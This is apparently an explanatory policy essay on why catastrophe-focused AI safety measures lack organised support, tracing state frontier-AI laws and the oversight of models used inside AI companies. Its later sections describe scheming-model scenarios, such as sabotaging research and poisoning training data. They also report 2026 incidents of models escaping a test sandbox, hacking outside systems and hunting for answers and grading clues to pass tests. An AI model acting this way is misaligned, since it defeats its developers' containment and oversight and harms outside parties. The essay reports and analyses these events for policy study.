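# AI safety measures supported mainly by people worried about catastrophe

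## What makes a measure catastrophe-specific, and why such measures struggle politically

AI safety policy is the set of laws, tests and company practices meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. Much of it deals with harms that already happen, such as fraud with cloned voices, biased hiring software, or chatbots that give children dangerous advice. Another part deals with catastrophe, which can mean mass-casualty harm, such as an engineered pandemic started with an AI model's help, or loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A catastrophe-specific measure is a rule that would lose its main justification if we ignored both of these risks.

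Five proposals are the most likely to count as catastrophe-specific. They apply mostly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The first is oversight of internal deployment, which is a company's own use of a model it built, released or not. The second is testing for loss of control and for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend while appearing to cooperate. The third is limits on automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design, train and test new AI models. The fourth is licensing, which would forbid a developer to train, use or release a model until an authority approves. Licensing would usually apply above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The fifth is pause capacity, the legal power and technical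 means to halt AI development or use.

Three other terms often come up in these debates. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document listing the dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who has almost as much access to a developer's systems as an employee. Preemption, which is currently debated in the United States, means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

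### Two claims, and a test for each

Both critics and supporters say that rules of this kind have no constituency, meaning no organised group willing to spend money, votes or effort to pass a measure and keep it in force. They usually conflate the claim that only catastrophic risk justifies the measure with the claim that only people worried about catastrophe campaign for it. Either claim can be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

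To check the claim about reasons, one can ask whether a legislator would still want the rule if everyone were certain that no AI system would ever kill thousands of people or escape human control. Some reason nearly always remains, because almost any duty on an AI company produces information that somebody could use. So one also has to ask whether the remaining reason would be enough to justify the rule's actual burden, or whether something less burdensome would do the same job. The answer is a matter of degree, which is why the definition includes the word "main".

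Checking the claim about campaigners requires a list of who has testified, lobbied or spent money for the measure, and on what grounds. Opinion polls do not belong on it, because a person who tells a pollster that AI needs more regulation has given up nothing to get it and may never vote on the issue. A group may be missing from the list only because a bill failed before the group heard of it. An organisation may also argue in public from child safety while its donors worry about extinction, so one has to look at funding as well as testimony.

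A measure can meet one test and not the other. A trade union might back a power to halt AI development because it wants to protect jobs. The measure would then have a second group of supporters, but its main justification would be the same. Conversely, outside checks on the AI agents that a company runs internally might protect its customers from data theft, but customers who do not know the agents exist will not lobby for the checks.

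### Incident reporting and a power to halt training

An incident-reporting rule requires developers to notify an authority when one of their systems has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Most of the case for such a rule does not depend on the risk of catastrophe. Regulators of aviation and medicines collect such reports because ordinary accidents recur and people can learn from them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a "serious incident" broadly enough to include a single death, damage to property or the environment, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights.

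The campaigners for incident reporting also include people who aren't mainly worried about catastrophe. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil-society groups, launched a public database of AI incidents in 2020, and a large share of its entries are everyday failures such as self-driving car crashes and biased software. Insurers need loss data, and lawyers for injured people need records. But whether a reporting requirement is catastrophe-specific depends on how the law defines "incident". If a legislature limits the term to loss of control and near-misses that could have caused mass casualties, most of the other reasons for reporting no longer apply, and most of the other backers lose interest.

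A standby power to halt training would let an official order a developer to stop training a model, for example after test results suggested that the model was deceiving its testers. People who aren't worried about catastrophe have little reason to support this power. A model still in training has no customers to defraud or mislead. Training uses a lot of electricity and may use copyrighted text, but a grid operator can refuse a connection and a court can award damages without a power to halt training on safety grounds. Workers who fear for their jobs have more reason to care how employers use a finished model.

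Campaigners are harder to classify. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The organisers were among those worried about catastrophe, but their letter also raised propaganda and the automation of jobs, and the signatories had varied motives. Signing a letter also takes little effort, and signatories would count as a constituency only if they paid for lobbyists or kept campaigning after the next bill failed.

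### Why organised support is hard to build

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the standard account of why some interests organise and others do not. It starts from goods that reach everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose a good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. That member will pay the full cost alone only when F × V is greater than C. Somebody often meets this condition in a small group with large stakes, but almost nobody does in a large group, where each member does best to let the others pay.

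In a hypothetical example, a rule is worth $10 to each of 300 million people, or $3 billion in total. If the campaign for it costs $20 million, no beneficiary will fund it for a $10 return, although the group would gain 150 times the cost. A company that expects the rule to cost it $200 million will readily spend $20 million to stop it. Olson noted that large associations get around this problem by offering members benefits that outsiders cannot have, such as insurance or a professional journal. Campaigners against catastrophe have few such benefits to offer.

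Protection from catastrophe is close to an extreme case of the free-rider problem. Its beneficiaries include foreigners, who have no vote, and people not yet born, who cannot join any group. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of how laypeople judge human extinction, cites the argument that societies underinvest in reducing catastrophic risk because nobody can exclude free riders from the benefit.

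Olson's inequality also suggests that the campaign for a catastrophe-specific measure will consist of a small number of intensely worried people and their donors. A few people value avoiding catastrophe so highly, or have so much money, that they find it worth paying even if nobody else does. Critics hold this pattern against these measures, but it would appear whether or not a measure was worth having. A sceptic can still reply that support is weak because the evidence of danger is weak, and Olson's theory doesn't rule that out.

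Olson's account leaves out who bears the cost. The political scientist James Q. Wilson added this factor in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book on nine US regulatory programmes. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of the book, sets out Wilson's four types of politics, which depend on whether costs and benefits fall on identifiable groups or spread across the population. The examples in the grid come from a teaching slide by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB 2001).

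| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

A power to halt training fits what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, because the public at large would benefit and a handful of developers would bear the cost. Such a rule tends to pass only when a skilled "policy entrepreneur" rouses a public that would not have organised by itself. A broad incident-reporting rule is closer to interest-group politics. Developers bear the cost here too, but insurers and injured people's lawyers gain something definite, and the cost to each developer is far smaller than that of a halted training run.

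Peter Schuck, another reviewer of the book, objected that often no one knows how the costs and benefits will fall, and DeLong considered this objection crucial. It applies to AI. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely sees an enormous, diffuse benefit in a halt power, while someone who thinks it fanciful sees only a concentrated cost, so the two will classify the measure differently.

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener has argued that rarity makes matters worse. His *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) describes the neglect of rare catastrophes, which differs from the familiar tragedy of the commons, where herders overgraze a shared pasture because each gains from one more animal. According to a lecture summary from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, societies can overcome the ordinary tragedy by learning from experience to act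 together. Herders can see the grass disappear, but societies have no such experience of a disaster that has never happened.

Wiener named three mechanisms. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and none do for an unprecedented danger (he called this the "unavailability heuristic"). Concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, an effect known as mass numbing. The threat of lawsuits or punishment loses its force when the damage would exceed anything a company could pay, or would destroy the institutions that might make it pay. Wiener also thought that experts worry more than the public about these rare risks, whereas the public is often more alarmed about familiar ones. This leaves the people who understand the case with too little support from voters.

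### What voters reward

The best-known evidence on how voters treat prevention concerns floods, storms and earthquakes. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) combined election returns, federal spending records and disaster damage for nearly all of the 3,141 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal programmes into relief (such as payments to farmers for lost crops) and preparedness (such as flood control), and tested whether the president's party did better in a county that had received more of either kind of spending in the three years before an election. Their regressions compared each county with itself over time and controlled for national swings.

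Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its margin of error rules out an effect close in size to that of relief.

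Preparedness spending nevertheless reduced damage. A 1% increase over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage over the next four-year cycle, about $49.4 million, or $7.37 saved for each dollar spent. After accounting for interest and depreciation, Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness was worth about $15 over its lifetime. They cautioned that this is an average, and that the next project would probably return less than the best ones already built. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

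Voters' response to disaster spending depended more on who received the money than on when it was spent. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but showed no response to relief for collective purposes such as clearing debris, a pattern that resembles Olson's distinction between private and collective goods. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness spending paid directly to them. Short-sightedness, the obvious explanation, does not fit the data well in its usual sense. Spending in the year just before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term.

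*Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2024) reports a similar result for French mayors who ran again between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster lowered a mayor's chances of re-election. Prevention plans reduced the harm to the municipal budget, but voters gave mayors no credit for the plans.

Surveys suggest that voters do value prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. Asked which the government should prioritise, 69% chose prevention and 20% relief. The respondents also rated imaginary governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising it on relief. A follow-up survey in 2023, when Covid had faded from the news, again found a strong preference for prevention.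 The samples were not random draws from the population, but votes on actual ballots point the same way. State legislatures put 11 disaster-preparedness measures to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022, and nine (82%) passed, compared with about 75% of all measures that legislatures referred to voters at those elections.

The two sets of findings are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Survey respondents were told what the governor had done, whereas in real elections the news covers relief but not a levee that holds. Politicians may also misread the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment on US state legislators and the public, found people equally interested in preparedness and relief, and concluded that legislators were failing to use that support. This suggests that AI safety measures can easily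 poll well and still lack a constituency.

The analogy with AI has weak points. Healy and Malhotra studied public spending, whereas most AI rules put costs on companies and very little on the treasury, so voters have less spending to resent or benefit from. Natural disasters are also common. In 95% of the study's county-election observations, at least one event in the preceding three years had done $50,000 of damage or more. Voters with that experience still gave no credit for preparedness, which if anything suggests worse prospects for measures against an unprecedented danger.

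### Where the theories fall short

Diffuse interests sometimes win anyway. In 1982, DeLong described fifteen years of "explosive regulatory growth" in US environmental, health and safety, and consumer law, fields where benefits are often diffuse and identifiable companies pay. The usual example of Wilson's entrepreneur is the lawyer Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked the car industry. Congress passed a national traffic safety law the following year. But Nader could point to existing victims, because almost 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads.

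A sudden disaster can also build support for protective measures for a while. Experts called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, and little happened. After Hurricane Katrina that August, Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control with 64% of the vote. Healy and Malhotra pointed out that the measure passed even in Los Angeles and Orange counties, where most of the money would bring no direct benefit. Such concern fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repair of the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the whole drop. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, describes both too little preparation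 before a disaster and overreaction after it.

Governments may be able to make preparedness visible without a disaster. In the late 1990s the US federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in planning the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the vote share of the Democrats, who held the presidency, changed by 1.9 points more in their favour in those communities' counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra considered this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where the programme reportedly helped to limit the damage.

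Organised interests also take up diffuse causes for their own ends. DeLong cites *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), in which Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler describe how US clean-air law came to favour producers of high-sulphur coal. The law in effect required new power stations to fit scrubbers whatever coal they burned. Cleaner coal therefore lost its advantage, and the producers of dirtier coal ended up on the same side as environmentalists. A list of campaigners drawn up before this alliance formed would have left out the coal producers.

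Once an agency exists to enforce a rule, its officials can also become its defenders. Wilson observed that regulators organise much of their work around avoiding whatever their agency regards as a catastrophe. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration feared another thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects, far more than the deaths of patients waiting for a medicine to be approved. Wilson also insisted that both ideas and interests matter, and he thought a single explanation of regulatory politics would be of little use.

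Even a measure with almost no purpose other than preventing catastrophe can succeed. In 2005 Congress directed NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, although asteroids have killed hardly anyone in modern times. Taxpayers share the cost of the search, and no company stood to lose from it. A power to halt AI training would benefit much the same people, but a few very large companies would bear the cost.

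## State AI safety laws: which clauses were cut and which survived

California lawmakers tried to put costs of this kind on developers in 2024. Both houses passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. The bills imposed very different duties, but the author, governor and compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations were the same, so comparing them is a rough natural experiment on which clauses a state can enact.

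New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Much of this history fits the hypothesis that clauses specific to catastrophic risks survive when they only require developers to disclose something, and fail when they forbid something or give someone the power to stop it.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm" from models that passed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight. Few of the bill's duties would make sense without these dangers.

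Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make a "full shutdown" possible, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and under what conditions it would shut a model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the state's attorney general the full version on request.

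A full shutdown meant halting the training of a covered model and switching off every copy under the developer's control. The developer would have decided when to use this power, which critics called a kill switch, under conditions it had written itself. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction if the developer broke the law. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would also have had to check who their biggest customers were and be able to shut down those customers' models.

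The most restrictive clause applied to models after training. If a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm, the developer could not release it and could use it internally only for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

The bill also required a yearly independent audit from 2026 and a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of any safety incident. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for later violations.

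### Who backed SB 1047 and who fought it

By June 2024, 39 organisations supported SB 1047, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Most were AI safety groups, small AI companies and investors. Two of the bill's three co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth group. Supporters also included the California branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and the Latino Community Foundation, so even the strong version of the bill had some backers from outside the AI safety world.

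Nearly all of the 19 opponents were business associations. They included technology groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, but also the California Land Title Association and a fuel retailers' group, which had no obvious stake in frontier AI. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition. Alliances like this, in which groups trade favors, are one advantage that established business lobbies have over new campaigns.

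The lists record positions on the whole bill, but some of the letters address single clauses. The Chamber of Commerce objected that the shutdown duty would make developers responsible for copies they no longer controlled, which would discourage them from releasing models openly. It also criticized an exemption for harmless models because developers had to claim it before training, when there was no model to test. The committee addressed both objections by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and deleting the exemption.

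The committee also made parts of the bill stricter. It replaced an instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a plain prohibition, and it made audits compulsory. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model, which is close to licensing. The certificate requirement was removed by the end of the summer, and the final bill required only an annual audit.

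Legislators nevertheless passed the shutdown duty and the release ban. The Assembly voted 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to an encyclopedia article on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group led by academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Wiener then built SB 53 around transparency. The table compares SB 1047 with the enacted text of SB 53, taken from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The penalty and whistleblower entries for SB 53 come from the Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 53*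 (2025).

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training; redacted copy public | Public framework, which the developer must follow |
| Full shutdown | Capability required before training | No duty |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release and most internal use | No ban; public summaries of risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
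| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Computing clusters | Operators must check large customers and be able to shut them down | No duty |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle safety risks |

SB 53 requires developers to describe much of what SB 1047 would have required them to do. For example, SB 1047 would have required developers to put reasonable cybersecurity protections in place before training. SB 53 instead requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to explain in their frameworks how they secure unreleased models, but it sets no standard for the explanation.

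SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework, implement it and comply with it, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own rules. If a company promised in its framework to halt training after a certain test result, the state could fine it for continuing. But a company can leave that promise out, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to need a framework.

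SB 53 was stronger a few weeks before it passed. Earlier drafts would have required audits from 2030, allowed penalties of up to $10 million, and made companies publish risk assessments for models they used internally. The final law lets companies send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead.

The list of supporters grew to more than 50. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, joined, as did the state's labour federation and children's groups such as Common Sense Media. The number of outright opponents fell from 19 to five. Four other groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, had opposed SB 1047 outright but opposed this bill unless it was amended. They still objected to the revenue threshold, the reports on internal use and the fines.

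CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, survived in both bills although it had nothing to do with stopping catastrophes. Under the law, the University of California is the preferred host, and labour organisations get three seats on the body that will plan the cluster. The university and several unions supported SB 53. The list of supporters doesn't include their reasons, but CalCompute is the sort of concentrated benefit that, in Wilson's account, makes it worthwhile for a group to organise.

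### New York tries a release ban, and Illinois adds audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, nine months after Newsom's veto. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the bill would have required transparency and incident reports and barred releases that posed certain risks. The standard for the ban, "unreasonable risk of critical harm", closely followed SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the bill applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute. It gave them 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

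Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, known in New York as chapter amendments, as she signed the bill, and these removed the release ban. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended Act with SB 53 as a law that makes developers assess and disclose their risks. The law now covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. The 72-hour reporting deadline survived and is much stricter than California's.

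Even this version had opponents. While Hochul was deciding whether to sign the bill, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that proposals like those in California and New York would impose costs on other states that far exceeded their local benefits. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed the signed Act among the ten worst kinds of state AI policy.

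Illinois went further than either state. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The law also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies this audit as the main difference from the other two laws.

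An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law. Under SB 1047, developers would also have had to comply with a ban on releasing dangerous models, so an auditor would have had to examine the release decision. The Illinois audit is therefore weaker than the one Newsom vetoed, although the two clauses look alike.

The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with votes from both parties, despite President Trump's opposition to state AI laws (Fortune, 2026). Some people who dislike heavier regulation also support disclosure requirements. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026). He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

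### The governors' reasons and the industry's lobbying

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill didn't take into account whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wanted rules based on evidence. The passages that the Assembly committee reprinted don't mention the shutdown duty, the audits or the release ban.

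SB 53 kept the feature Newsom had criticised. It uses the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test, which narrows the law further towards large companies, although his own working group had cautioned against tests based on a developer's size. Most of the clauses that were cut were ones he had not singled out, which suggests that his stated objection was not the whole reason for the veto. But he had also complained of "stringent standards", and a governor could reasonably accept a crude threshold once the duties attached to it were light.

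The evidence of lobbying is better for SB 53's last weeks in the legislature. The committee wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and listed the removal of audits first among the changes. Expert advice cannot explain that cut, because the working group had stressed independent evaluation.

The two explanations are very hard to separate for the veto itself. A governor who believes that strict rules would drive companies out of California would veto the bill, and so would one who gives way to companies that threaten to leave. The veto also blocked all of SB 1047's clauses at once, so it doesn't show which of them led to it.

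### Do disclosure duties survive where prohibitions fail?

The hypothesis fits the prohibitions well. None of the three enacted laws includes California's proposed shutdown duty, the auditor's certificate, or the release bans proposed in both California and New York.

Loss of control fared much better as a subject. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk explicitly includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, wording absent from SB 1047's definition of critical harm. Developers must report most incidents under SB 53 only after someone has died or suffered harm. However, they must report a model without waiting for harm if it deceives them to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Politicians were evidently willing to include scheming in the law as long as developers only had to report it.

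SB 53 also dropped some of SB 1047's disclosure requirements. SB 1047 would have made developers describe when they would shut a model down and how their tests addressed the risk of a model helping to create another dangerous one. Neither item is among the ten topics that an SB 53 framework must cover. SB 53 also doesn't require cluster operators to keep records on customers, as SB 1047 would have. Finally, SB 1047 would have required reports of events that only raised the risk of critical harm, which would have covered many more near-misses than SB 53 does.

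Audit requirements fit the hypothesis poorly. They forbid nothing, but California rejected them in 2024 and 2025. Illinois passed them less than nine months after the second rejection, which may be partly because the danger had become easier to see. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report, notes that in the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. But no evidence links the Illinois vote to those incidents.

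A simpler explanation is that clauses survive when they place little burden on the leading developers. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The legislature also found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. This explanation and the disclosure hypothesis mostly predict the same results. The Illinois audits are some evidence against the simpler explanation, since they go beyond the practices Anthropic listed.

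There are also few independent cases. According to Ziosi, SB 53 inspired the later New York and Illinois frameworks, so their resemblance to it partly reflects copying. Legislatures in two states passed release bans, and the governors removed them. A different governor might have signed either bill, so the evidence against prohibitions is weaker than a count of clauses suggests.

States restrict AI products when the harm is more familiar. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a growing number of states, both Republican-led and Democratic-led, had limited how chatbots may interact with people, especially children. So the resistance to SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act was probably not a general refusal to restrict AI companies. Both bills could have blocked a company from releasing its most valuable product because of a danger that had not yet happened.

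## Oversight of AI used inside the companies that build it

Most rules for AI companies take effect when a company releases a model, but its staff may already have used that model for months. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before the public could try it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, at least six weeks before the company announced it.

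Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that lawmakers wrongly assumed AI, like most products, needs regulating only once it is released. Most products can harm few people before they leave the factory, but an internal AI model does real work, often with fewer safeguards than the public version. Researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model read private code, change experimental code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do on the company's servers.

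Outsiders see very little of how AI companies use their models internally. Once a model is public, users, academics and journalists find its faults and report them. Outsiders learn about an internal model's faults only if the company or an employee discloses them, or if somebody outside gets hurt.

### How harm could begin before release

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, published an early and detailed account of the danger in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper concentrates on two scenarios, one about a misaligned model (a model with aims its developer did not intend) and the other about people.

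In the first scenario, which could happen without a release, a developer unknowingly uses a scheming model for AI research. The model gains access to code and computing power through its ordinary tasks, so nobody has a reason to object. It could then manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the next model's training data, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). If staff also rely on the model to check its successor, they may be falsely reassured.

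In the second scenario, a company's internal models improve much faster than any on sale. The few people who control them could build up economic and political power before any government noticed, and Stix and colleagues worry that this could disrupt democratic institutions. A single employee could also do damage on a smaller scale. Kwon and Casper point out that internal users can sometimes edit a system's standing instructions, and could therefore turn it towards harmful goals on purpose or by accident.

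Outsiders might also steal an internal model. It may be more capable than any public one, and a thief might get a version that refuses no requests. The best protections include networks with no internet connection, hardware that makes the model hard to copy, and monitoring of staff. Kwon and Casper note that these measures are expensive and slow the work, so a company racing its competitors has a strong incentive to put them off.

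When Stix and colleagues set out these arguments in 2025, the arguments were mostly about the future, and the paper acknowledged that very little information existed about how companies used AI internally. There is still no public case of a model sabotaging its developer's research or of insiders using a model to seize power, but since the summer of 2026 there have been cases of internal models attacking outsiders.

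### The containment failures of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models exploited flaws in the test environment, which was meant to keep them off the internet, and escaped. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, through a previously unknown vulnerability. This account comes from *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. A recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a report by Euronews.

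*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how OpenAI models, apparently trying to pass a test, looked online for answers to its hacking challenges, and then for clues about the grading, instead of solving the challenges themselves. The cheating would have done no harm inside a secure environment, but this one was too weak to contain agents that were trying to escape as a step towards a better score. OpenAI's staff also gave the agents plenty of time and computing power without monitoring them.

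People disagree about how much this proves. MacCarthy and Beier blame poor experimental design and say that available controls might have contained the models, though they add that no test environment is perfect. Ajeya Cotra of METR, the nonprofit that assessed the attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". I think one can accept MacCarthy and Beier's account of the cause and still be alarmed, because the models did pursue an unintended goal through a series of obstacles. But that goal was a test score, which is weaker evidence for the scheming scenario than a model hiding long-term aims would be.

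More cases have come out since. MacCarthy and Beier mention attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and cite a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. Many were probably minor, but a rule that applied only at release would have done nothing about any that happened during development.

### What US rules cover

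California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. The Carnegie Endowment connects this clause to growing concern about AI systems that evade their controls. The developer must also review its risk assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company, and must note any connection with internal use in its incident reports.

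A developer sends the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the text quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law lets the developer specify "another reasonable schedule", though people usually call the summaries quarterly. The developer doesn't have to hand over the test results behind them.

New York's RAISE Act has clauses on internal use nearly identical to SB 53's, according to Kwon and Casper. It also requires large developers to register with the state every two years, so officials at least know which companies to ask. But it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, and employees may be the only people who can report that an internal summary is wrong.

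Even SB 53 might not have required a report on an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If an agent broke into another company's servers during a hacking test but injured no one, the incident could fall outside both the law's rule on actual harm and its exception for models that deceive their developers.

Ziosi and the other contributors to Carnegie's November 2026 report on SB 53 say California is still in the early stages of implementing the law. The state has yet to settle how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The contributors think it will need to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They judge the law favourably overall, but some of them are not neutral. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, helped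 lead the working group that first outlined the law's approach and has since joined Anthropic.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is insufficient. I think the incidents support this view for internal use, because OpenAI could have described its test environment accurately in a framework and the models would still have escaped from it.

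At the federal level, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Neither commitment depends on a model's release, so both could cover internal use. How much internal use they cover will probably depend on the minimum standards for internal controls, due by January 31, 2027.

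### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The European Union has stronger powers than California, but lawyers disagree about whether those powers cover unreleased models. The AI Act distinguishes between AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them, so the legal arguments differ for each.

The Act applies to providers that put AI systems "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this can cover a company's internal tools. For models, the main scope clause mentions only placing them on the market. But one of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation without creating duties themselves, says a model should also count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A developer that connects a new model to its own code and tools has arguably done this.

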